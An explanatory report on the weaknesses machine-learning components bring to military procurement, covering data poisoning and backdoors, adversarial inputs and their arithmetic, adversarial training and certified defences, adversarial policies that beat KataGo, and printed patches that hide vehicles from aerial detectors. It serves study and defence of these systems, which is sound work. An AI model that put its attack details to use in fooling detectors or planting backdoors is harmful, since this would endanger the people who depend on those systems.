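# Vulnerabilities that machine learning adds to military systems bought over a ten-year horizon

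## Machine-learning components and the claim that they add new weaknesses

Machine learning is a way of making software that gets its behaviour from examples, whereas older programs follow rules written by a programmer. Armed forces mostly use it inside larger systems. In a drone, for instance, learned software may pick out vehicles in the video while conventional code flies the aircraft and runs the radio. The learned part is called a machine-learning component. The program inside it is the model, and the numbers that determine what the model does are its weights. Models range from simple ones with a few weights to large ones with hundreds of billions.

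Military AI predates the Pentagon's focus on machine learning. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) goes back to Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, and to DART, a program from the late 1980s that helped the US plan the transport of troops and supplies. Programmers wrote out most of the reasoning in both. The Pentagon made machine learning a priority only around April 2017, when it set up Project Maven to speed up adoption. Three years later, researchers in Cambridge told the UK Parliament that buying this technology was likely to bring new vulnerabilities, with risks that would last for decades.

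### How a model learns, and where armed forces put it

In a hypothetical example, a defence ministry orders a reconnaissance drone in 2027, fields it in 2032 and keeps it until the 2050s. Real programmes may take longer. In January 2025, a member of the Commons Defence Committee complained that the Ministry of Defence spends 10 to 15 years building a ship, tank or aircraft (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). The drone carries a camera and a vehicle detector, which draws a box around anything it classes as a tank, truck or missile launcher and attaches a confidence score. An analyst on the ground then decides what to report.

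The drone's maker starts with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own tasks, and trains it further on aerial pictures in which people have marked the vehicles. For each picture, the model gives an answer and the training program computes the loss, a number that increases the further the answer is from the human label. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as that weight alone increases, and η is a small step size. After many steps, most of the model's answers on the training pictures are right.

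Engineers then test the model on marked pictures that they kept out of training and count the mistakes. The score holds for similar pictures but is weak evidence about any others. In use, the detector gets pictures that nobody has marked, so nothing on board can check its answers. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, explains that some models keep learning in service. The drone's model does not, because its weights stay frozen.

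Lohn also points out that a model learns whatever patterns its training data contain, wanted or not. If nearly all the tanks in the training pictures stand on snow, the detector may well learn to treat snow as part of a tank's appearance.

Machine learning has many military uses besides vehicle detection, and Kunertova (2026) sorts them by type of model in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. Classifiers recognise ships, aircraft and buildings in imagery and separate radio signals of interest from noise. A drone that has lost GPS to jamming can find its position by comparing the view from its downward camera with stored satellite pictures. Prediction models forecast which stocks will need maintenance and how much fuel a unit will use, and suggest to planners what the enemy may do next. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, summarise long documents and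 translate.

The stakes vary a lot across that list. Kunertova concentrates on weapons platforms and commanders' decision-support systems, and thinks an enemy is comparatively unlikely to attack a maintenance model. The AI handbook from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) covers similar uses and gives equal space to their limits, including biased data, opacity, vulnerability to deception and the difficulty of testing.

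A system with a vulnerable model is not always vulnerable itself. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision model misclassifies a doctored stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic. The drone's analyst is a similar safeguard, since he or she can look at a box and decide that the "launcher" is a bus. The analyst is much less likely to catch a launcher that the detector misses, because there is no box to draw attention to it.

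### What the 2020 evidence claimed

Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) submitted their evidence to a Commons Defence Committee inquiry into industrial policy. The committee wanted to know how to balance competition among suppliers against strategic choice and whether the country needed a new procurement strategy, according to Shephard Media's *UK Defence Select Committee relaunches industrial policy inquiry*. The inquiry ran from 5 March 2020 to 6 December 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Defence industrial policy*. The researchers used it to raise a problem about what the ministry was going to buy.

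The researchers claimed that many of the systems the ministry was likely to buy over the next 5 to 10 years would integrate AI and machine learning. They thought these systems were likely to be strategically important and to introduce new vulnerabilities, which would likely put the security of Britain and its allies at significant risk for decades. Counted from 2020, the 10-year period ends in 2030, so an order placed in 2027 falls within it.

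CSER named three classes of risk: safety, security and systemic. In common engineering usage, a safety risk is the risk of an accident, such as a detector mistaking a bus for a launcher without enemy involvement. A security risk involves an opponent who deliberately causes the mistake. Systemic risks come from how systems are connected, as when a whole fleet runs the same model and fails on the same day, or when a headquarters relies on a drone's reports and has no other source of information.

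CSER worried that the ministry could bring in these vulnerabilities by buying and deploying such systems "prematurely", meaning before they were technologically ready, safe and secure. It had reasons to think this might happen. Private companies led the market, and a handful of multinationals dominated its infrastructure and research. Products went out of date so fast that most systems on offer were novel. Developers rarely worked to the level of safety and security that defence needs. These conditions left the ministry with a possible skills gap, so the people signing the contracts might not be able to tell whether a system was ready. CSER also thought that discussions of responsible autonomy focused too much on the human operator at the end of the chain and too little on procurement, where it aimed most of its recommendations.

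This argument rests on market conditions and the researchers' dealings with procurement staff, and it includes no measured failure rates. In one place the new vulnerabilities are likely simply because the systems contain machine learning, but in another they depend on buying too early, which suggests that a more patient buyer could avoid them. Which version is right depends largely on whether time and effort can remove a learned model's weaknesses as they remove software bugs.

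### Bugs and learned weaknesses

Suppose the drone's radio software fails to check the length of incoming messages, and an attacker can run commands on board by sending one that is too long. This is an ordinary software flaw. An engineer can find the faulty line of code and write a patch that adds the missing check. The patch removes the flaw from every drone that gets the update and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

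Suppose the detector misses trucks that have a certain pattern printed on the roof. An engineer who inspects the code will find no faulty line to correct, because the failure comes from millions of weights acting together, none of them wrong on its own. The maker can retrain the model with pictures of patterned trucks, but a slightly different pattern may still cause the detector to miss them. Retraining also changes many weights at once, so the detector may get worse at something it used to do well, and somebody has to test the whole thing again.

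Lohn illustrates how easy such a weakness can be to find. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a grand old building at Georgetown, as a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, the classifier labelled it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack program had no more than 20 lines and took about a second to run. However, Lohn had the big advantage of an exact copy of the classifier, which he compares to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against the others. The altered picture also went straight into the classifier as a file, so the attack was not tested against the effects of a camera, weather or distance.

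Lohn concludes that repairing a learned weakness is more like repairing a hardware flaw than patching software, and that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. Later work has not overturned this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support modern cryptography. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Cryptography is a demanding comparison, though, since most ordinary software has no such proofs either.

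### The routes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants. The goals are the traditional ones of computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong outputs, an attack on confidentiality gets secrets out of it, and an attack on availability makes it slow or useless. Theft of the model can happen at any stage, and it deserves a row of its own because of what it makes possible afterwards. For the drone, the map looks like this:

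| | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Doctored pictures teach the detector to overlook one type of launcher | An intruder copies the training pictures from the maker's servers | Wrong labels in bulk leave the detector too inaccurate to use |
| **Use** | A patterned tarpaulin makes the detector miss a truck | Repeated queries reveal which pictures the model learned from | Crafted scenes take so long to process that the boxes arrive late |
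| **Theft of the model** | The enemy tries out patterns on a copy before the battle | The copy shows which vehicles the detector can recognise | The enemy searches the copy for scenes that overload it |

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data. One form plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the picture. The attacker therefore has to control some of the training data and something that the camera later sees. An adversarial input, such as a tarpaulin made to fool the camera's model, is designed by an opponent to make a model give a wrong output. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

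The attack in the bottom row can help an attacker carry out the one in the row above it. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access and can compute which changes to a picture will do the most damage. One with only black-box access has to watch the outputs or guess at the design. According to Lohn, a few hundred or a few thousand observed inputs and outputs can be enough to work out how a model behaves. This is a realistic danger for a commercial service that answers anyone who pays. But the drone's boxes appear on an analyst's screen, where the enemy can't see them, so an enemy seems more likely to learn about the model from a shot-down airframe or a spy at the supplier.

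Lohn stresses that several of these attacks require no break-in. The person who lays out the tarpaulin never touches the drone or its network, and a poisoner may only have to alter public data that the developers will later download, so a firewall would not prevent either attack.

### Whether the vulnerabilities are new in kind

In a March 2026 Atlantic Council report produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova argues that the vulnerabilities military AI creates differ from existing cyber risks in their consequences, not in kind. Once an alliance depends on these systems to see, decide and act, interference with their data, models or computers can do far more harm than the same interference did before.

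The report draws on published sources, interviews and a closed expert workshop. The experts named four things an enemy would most likely do to a military AI system: blind the sensors on surveillance platforms, feed the algorithms misleading data that fit no pattern, cut undersea cables, and spy on suppliers' laboratories. Only the misleading data require a learned model as the target. The experts also rated people as the most vulnerable element, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for phishing and lose skills that they hand over to machines. These judgements are about what enemies will choose to do more than how a model fails when attacked, and Kunertova grants that adding AI exposes existing systems to attacks on the model itself.

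Lohn disagrees, as do Vassilev and colleagues at NIST. Vassilev and colleagues argue that the statistical nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that traditional software faces. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) take a middle position in *Odyssey*, a technical report from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They argue that the attacks are new but the damage is familiar, and they match each attack to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses and their effects. Poisoning comes under "modify data", an adversarial input under "hide activities" or "bypass protection mechanisms", and an input that makes a model run slowly under ordinary denial of service.

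Kunertova is right, then, if the weaknesses are judged by their effects. Every column of the table would also apply to an ordinary computer network, and copying the training pictures is simply theft from a server. Armies were also fooling reconnaissance with dummy tanks and netting long before anyone trained a detector, and even the difficulty of repair has a precedent in hardware.

The case for novelty is stronger when it concerns how an attacker gets in. A pattern designed to fool a detector can work even when people can plainly see it, unlike camouflage, which has to fool a person. Winder and colleagues give the civilian example of Cylance, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning. Researchers got malware past it by adding extra strings of text to the file, which didn't change how the malware worked. They had studied what the product's model classified as harmless and didn't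 need to break into the product itself.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "new". The vulnerabilities described in the 2020 evidence need not be new in kind, because a drone with a learned detector still has weaknesses that a drone without one lacks. Kunertova could accept that, and both sides expect the consequences to reach national level, but they disagree about how to respond. If these are cyber risks with higher stakes, a ministry can rely on its existing practices, and Kunertova's most plausible scenario relies on disciplined cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply. Those practices would protect the maker's servers and the drone's radio, but they would not enable the detector to recognise the patterned truck again. That requires new pictures, retraining and retesting, on an aircraft that the ministry means to fly into the 2050s.

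## How adversarial inputs make a model fail

Researchers have studied the contest between attackers and retrained models for more than a decade, mostly by altering image files in ways too small for people to notice. Small changes are convenient because they leave no doubt about the right answer. A picture of a truck still shows a truck after the change, so a model that now labels it as something else is wrong.

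### The worst change within a limit

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the definition that much of the later work uses. The attacker takes a picture and looks for the change that does the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and y is its correct label. θ stands for all the model's weights, and L is the loss, which training is meant to lower. δ lists the change to each pixel, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, usually every δ that changes no pixel's brightness by more than a small amount ε. The adversarial input is x + δ for the δ in S that gives the highest loss.

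The attacker reverses training by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels to raise the loss. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so attack programs search for a good approximation. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around a single picture and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search comes close to the worst case. A model's "robust accuracy", the share of pictures it still gets right under attack, is therefore only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it.

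The choice of S is also less obvious than it looks. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI experts, points out that attacks are hard to separate from things people do anyway, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera. An army has the same difficulty with mud and camouflage netting. An enemy who prints a pattern on a tarpaulin also has no reason to keep the change within ε.

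### Why many tiny changes add up

A very simple detector shows how the arithmetic works. It takes a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, in which each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and reports a vehicle if the total score is above zero. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. A picture of a truck scores +1.5, well above the threshold.

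The attacker can change each pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so every change lowers the score. Changing an average pixel lowers it by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but changing all 10,000 lowers it by 2.0. The truck now scores −0.5, so the detector misses it.

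Random changes of the same size would do almost no harm, because most would cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 in size and a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. So a maker could test the detector on thousands of grainy pictures and never see the problem.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule behind this example: the score can move by ε·m·n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average absolute weight and n the number of pixels. A real network isn't a single weighted sum, but one calculation, of the same kind used in training, shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With a fairly large ε of 0.25, this attack caused a network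 that read handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recalculate the direction after each one, and bring any pixel that has moved by more than ε back within that limit.

### Attacks on a model that the attacker does not have

All of this needs white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar pictures, compute the attack on the substitute and try it on the target. This often works, even when the two models have different designs and were trained on different pictures.

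A transferred attack works less well than a direct one, though. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second digit-reading network to resist attacks, then tested attacks made for each network on the other. Inputs made to fool the hardened network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one, compared with 89.4% from a direct attack. Inputs made to fool the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the hardened one. Mądry and colleagues found a similar gap with a hardened classifier of small photographs, which got 46% right against an attacker who had its weights and 64% against weaker black-box attacks. According to Musser and colleagues, an attack may fail to transfer even between versions of one model if its owner keeps updating it or adapts it differently for each device.

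Keeping the drone's weights secret helps but doesn't rule out an attack. The drone's maker started from a foundation model, and if that model is openly downloadable, the enemy can train the same model on its own labeled aerial pictures. A substitute built that way would probably resemble the real detector more closely than the independently trained networks in these experiments did.

### Patterns that people do not use

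The best-known explanation of why an attack on one model also works on others also explains why the weakness exists. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label but people don't notice or use. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves its predictions, so it learns the faint ones along with obvious features such as wheels and ears. Two models trained on similar pictures learn many of the same faint patterns, and an attack that alters those patterns fools both.

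Suppose each picture x belongs to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from the picture. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Features that are useful but not robust make a model vulnerable, because a small change to a picture can make them point to the wrong class.

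Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each picture they picked a new category at random, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier answered "cat", and stored the picture with that label. To a person, the pictures in this new collection look mislabelled. They then trained a fresh classifier on it and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, all pictures from the same category got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the classifier trained on them still got 43.7% right.

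This is strong evidence that the attack changes something informative, since a classifier can't learn to recognise real cats from meaningless noise. But not all adversarial inputs work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that exploit no useful pattern and from which a new model learns nothing. People may also be able to perceive the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial pictures and did well above chance on most of them.

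Goodfellow and colleagues had a different explanation, that networks behave too much like the weighted sum in the truck example. The attack they built on that idea works, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks' responses and found them less linear along the direction of such an attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

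*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer, competing explanation. It starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal images, but an attacker can push many overlapping features at once until the total is large. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure of overlap. They also say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted yet.

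A buyer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because both suggest that making the detector more robust is likely to make it worse at finding trucks when nobody is attacking it. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, a maker who removes the fragile patterns throws away real information. On Gorton and Lewis's, a more robust network has less capacity for its size. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe cases where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

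### Training against attacks, and what it costs

The main defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the average runs over the pictures and labels in the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before, and the outer minimum is the maker's. In practice the training program takes a batch of pictures, attacks them using the current weights, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right labels to the attacked versions. The new weights have new weak points, so the program has to attack the next batch afresh. With a ten-step attack, this takes roughly ten times as much computing as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network has to be considerably larger.

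Adversarial training works up to a point. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an early form of it cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%, as the cancelling in the truck example would suggest.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The newest models in the survey date from 2024. Without an attack, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier with no defence. Under attack, it got 75.28% right, a big improvement on the 46% of 2017, especially as the test has become harder. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, can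 still defeat it on a quarter of the pictures.

Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the robust ones lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points. None of these collections contains military imagery, but if a vehicle detector lost as much accuracy as the ImageNet models, it would get about 85 more vehicles wrong in every 1,000, even when nobody was attacking it.

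The scores also depend heavily on the limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of about 47% when each pixel could change by 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, the last being roughly the score from guessing. The way a change is measured matters too, because a model may resist small changes to every pixel but fail when the attacker makes bigger changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the same leaderboard, reports that using several measures of change exposes failures that a single one misses.

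Other defences have mostly done worse. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that some defences gave a false sense of security because they hid the harmful direction from the attacker but left the weak points in place. An attacker could still find those points by approximating the hidden calculation. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's primer, concluded that defenders appeared to be losing and that their techniques were "easily defeated". It put more hope in safeguards around the model, like the drone's analyst. Musser and colleagues note that most attacks had so far taken place in research settings, so the evidence of broken defences comes largely from researchers testing each other's work.

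### What a certificate covers

Randomized smoothing is an attempt to escape this cycle with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a widely used version in 2019. The system makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and gives the most common answer. A small change to the original picture can't shift the mix of noisy copies much, so if one answer leads by a large enough margin, it must remain the most common.

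The proof gives a distance R within which no change can alter the answer:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote (it must be more than half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. To get the size of an attack on the same scale, one squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

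This guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it covers only small changes. The attack on the 10,000-pixel truck picture has a size of 2.0 on this scale, so a certificate of 0.58 would not cover it. Spread evenly over the picture, 0.58 allows a change of about one and a half brightness steps per pixel. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.0, which already exceeds that limit, and a patterned tarpaulin changes many pixels by large amounts. Stronger noise would extend the certified distance, but it would also blur the details that the detector needs to tell a launcher from a bus.

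The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same for every nearby picture, but not that the answer is right. If the smoothed detector mistakes a launcher for a bus, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on all of those pictures. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. Running the model thousands of times per picture is also a heavy load for a drone's computer.

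### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The problem might fade as models improve, since a detector that had really learned what a truck looks like would not miss one because a few pixels shifted. The board game Go is a good test of this, because Go programs already play far better than people. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, but only with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had explained the handicap by saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

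Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights. The first version learned to make KataGo end the game too early, which worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo didn't look ahead. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, that version lost all 1,000 of its test games.

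Another attacker, trained against the protected program, found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An analyst who relied on the drone's confidence scores would get no more warning.

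The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of games against one other strong program and 3.5% against another. People transferred the strategy much better. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, even winning after giving it a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the former champion Ke Jie made a similar claim in an August 2026 livestream about beating top programs with deliberately senseless moves, but this evidence is anecdotal.

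KataGo's developers began to repair the program in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and two larger repairs. In one, attacker and defender took turns learning from each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table combines results from both studies with a figure from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

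| Program under attack | Repair | Win rate of the new attack (positions examined per move) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine-round program | Repeated attack and retraining | 81% (512); 42% (65,536) |
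| Vision transformer | Different network design | 78% (65,536) |

The two win rates against the nine-round program come from different attackers, and the one that won 81% of its games won only 4% once the program examined 4,096 positions. The repairs stopped the attacks that the programs had been trained against, and some new attacks weakened when the program looked further ahead. But every repaired program lost a large share of its games to some new attacker, which usually used another version of the ring. Another attack on the December 2023 program used no ring at all and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Human players can learn to spot every variation of the ring fairly easily.

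Attacking a model sometimes takes more computing than defending it. Retuning an attack against KataGo's official repair took 8% of the computing used for the repair, which fits Lohn's view that finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining. In the nine-round contest, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one known attack takes few resources, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program fully robust.

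KataGo's greater skill did not make it robust. It became superhuman by playing copies of itself, so it had a lot of practice against good moves and almost none against the strange ones that lead to a ring. More skill of the same kind doesn't fill that gap, because an attacker can look for whatever the practice left out. Go should also have been one of the easier cases to defend, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the game has no built-in conflict between playing well and playing safely.

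Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their experiments also let the attacker query a copy of the program at will, which an enemy without a copy of the drone's detector could not do. Even with that access, the ring attack took more than 2,000 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. Once somebody has found a trick, though, others may be able to use it without a copy, as the Go player did.

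Tseng and colleagues suggest one more defence, a program that keeps learning while its opponents search for a weakness. It would suit a Go server, which can change its program overnight. But the drone's weights stay frozen until the next update, so the enemy can keep searching the same detector for weaknesses.

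## Whether adversarial inputs work in the field

Most of the researchers who fooled image models in these experiments changed a file and fed it straight to the model. To do the same to the drone, an enemy would need access to its computer or data link, and anyone with that access could do far more damage than altering a few pixels would, as Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). An enemy without that access has to change the scene in front of the camera.

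Researchers usually attack image-recognition models in the physical world with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on or near an object to make the model miss or misidentify it. The attacker can use any colours inside the patch but can't change the rest of the image.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

An adversarial patch that works on a screen can lose effectiveness when it is printed, fitted to a vehicle and seen by a camera from a height and angle that the attacker doesn't choose. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measures several of these losses, mostly in a simulated city seen from the air.

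They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average about 46% less intense than those requested. They compared a patch limited to the printer's real colours with one that used an evenly spaced set of screen colours and otherwise had the same settings. The printable patch did better against some models and worse against others, so the loss of colour mattered less than one might expect. Removing all the limits at once, including those on fine detail, helped the attacker more, raising the success rate from 12.7% to 26.5% against a model that labels every pixel as vehicle or background.

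Distance and camera angle affected the printable patch's success rate much more than time of day did. Against the model that labels every pixel, the patch succeeded on 69.1% of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 m and on 3.6% of those seen from 50 to 63 m. At one typical setting, each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so a patch 2 m wide is about 36 pixels across and the camera blurs away any finer detail. The success rate was 28.9% when the camera looked almost straight down and zero when it was tilted more than 60 degrees from vertical. Across different times of day, the rate ranged from 10.8% to 17.4%.

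The attacker also has to design the patch before knowing which picture the drone will take. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable patch for each of 24 simulated pictures, the model failed to detect the vehicle every time. A single patch meant for all vehicles and views succeeded on 41.7% of the same pictures. An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights has to develop the patch on a different model, which lowers the success rate further.

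### Patches on and around cars

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 detector they had fine-tuned on overhead pictures of cars. They assumed white-box access and tried three patch placements: a sheet on the roof, three strips around the car, and strips along only its left and right sides.

YOLOv3 gives every box an objectness score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the box contains an object. In the digital test, Woo and Lee pasted a patch into a picture and averaged the percentage drop in each car's score. The strips around the car lowered scores the most, by an average of 85.51%. A drop of that size would lower a score of 0.90 to about 0.13.

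This measure needs two pictures that are identical except for the patch, and a moving camera outdoors can't produce them. The outdoor measure is therefore the car's average score in frames with the patch divided by its average score in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the car's average score to a quarter of its usual level.

Woo and Lee discuss outdoor results that their table credits to Du, Chen and colleagues. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), by Du and colleagues, reports the same figures, so these results are not from a second, independent experiment. Du and colleagues printed the patches, including a roof sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m, and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 m.

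| Placement | Average cut in score, digital test | Score ratio outdoors, side street (40 m) | Score ratio outdoors, car park (60 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 0.197 to 0.343 | 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.51% | 0.429 and 0.748 | Not tested |
| Strips on two sides | 67.43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29.06% | Not tested | Not tested |

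The order reversed outdoors, where the roof patch worked better than the strips. Woo and Lee's explanation is that strips on the ground only work if they sit in the right place relative to the car, so a small placement error or change of viewpoint spoils the effect. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

Whether these ratios would hide a car depends on the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector reports anything that scores above 0.5 and the car normally scores 0.9. A ratio of 0.343 lowers the score to 0.31, so the detector misses the car, but a ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector still finds it. The white car, parked in the sun both times, had a ratio of 0.285 in the side street and 0.746 in the car park. The patches at the two sites were different, so height may not be the only reason for the difference.

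Du and colleagues tested their attack under favourable conditions. They had the model's weights, and they designed each patch from hundreds of pictures of the street or car park where they later tested it, taken from the same height as the test. An enemy would rarely know so much about where a drone will fly.

They also didn't film the cars with a random pattern on the roof, so the outdoor results don't show how much of the effect came from the design and how much came from covering the roof with something unusual. Woo and Lee's digital test suggests that the second effect is large. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 56.2% to 6.0% with the designed roof patch and to 20.0% with a random one. The drop with the random patch was more than 70% as large as the drop with the designed one.

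### Patches compared with ordinary decals

Shrestha and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving every attack a control. They put an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles, measured the share that the model no longer detected, and subtracted it from the patch's success rate. The difference is the effect of the patch's design.

None of the four detectors tested had a net effect above +0.026, or 2.6 vehicles in every 100. Against the FCOS detector, one patch succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary decal. Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable, and one had a net effect of +0.596. The hypothetical drone's detector draws boxes, so the lower figures are more relevant to it, but a ministry might well buy a pixel-labelling model to map roads or damaged buildings.

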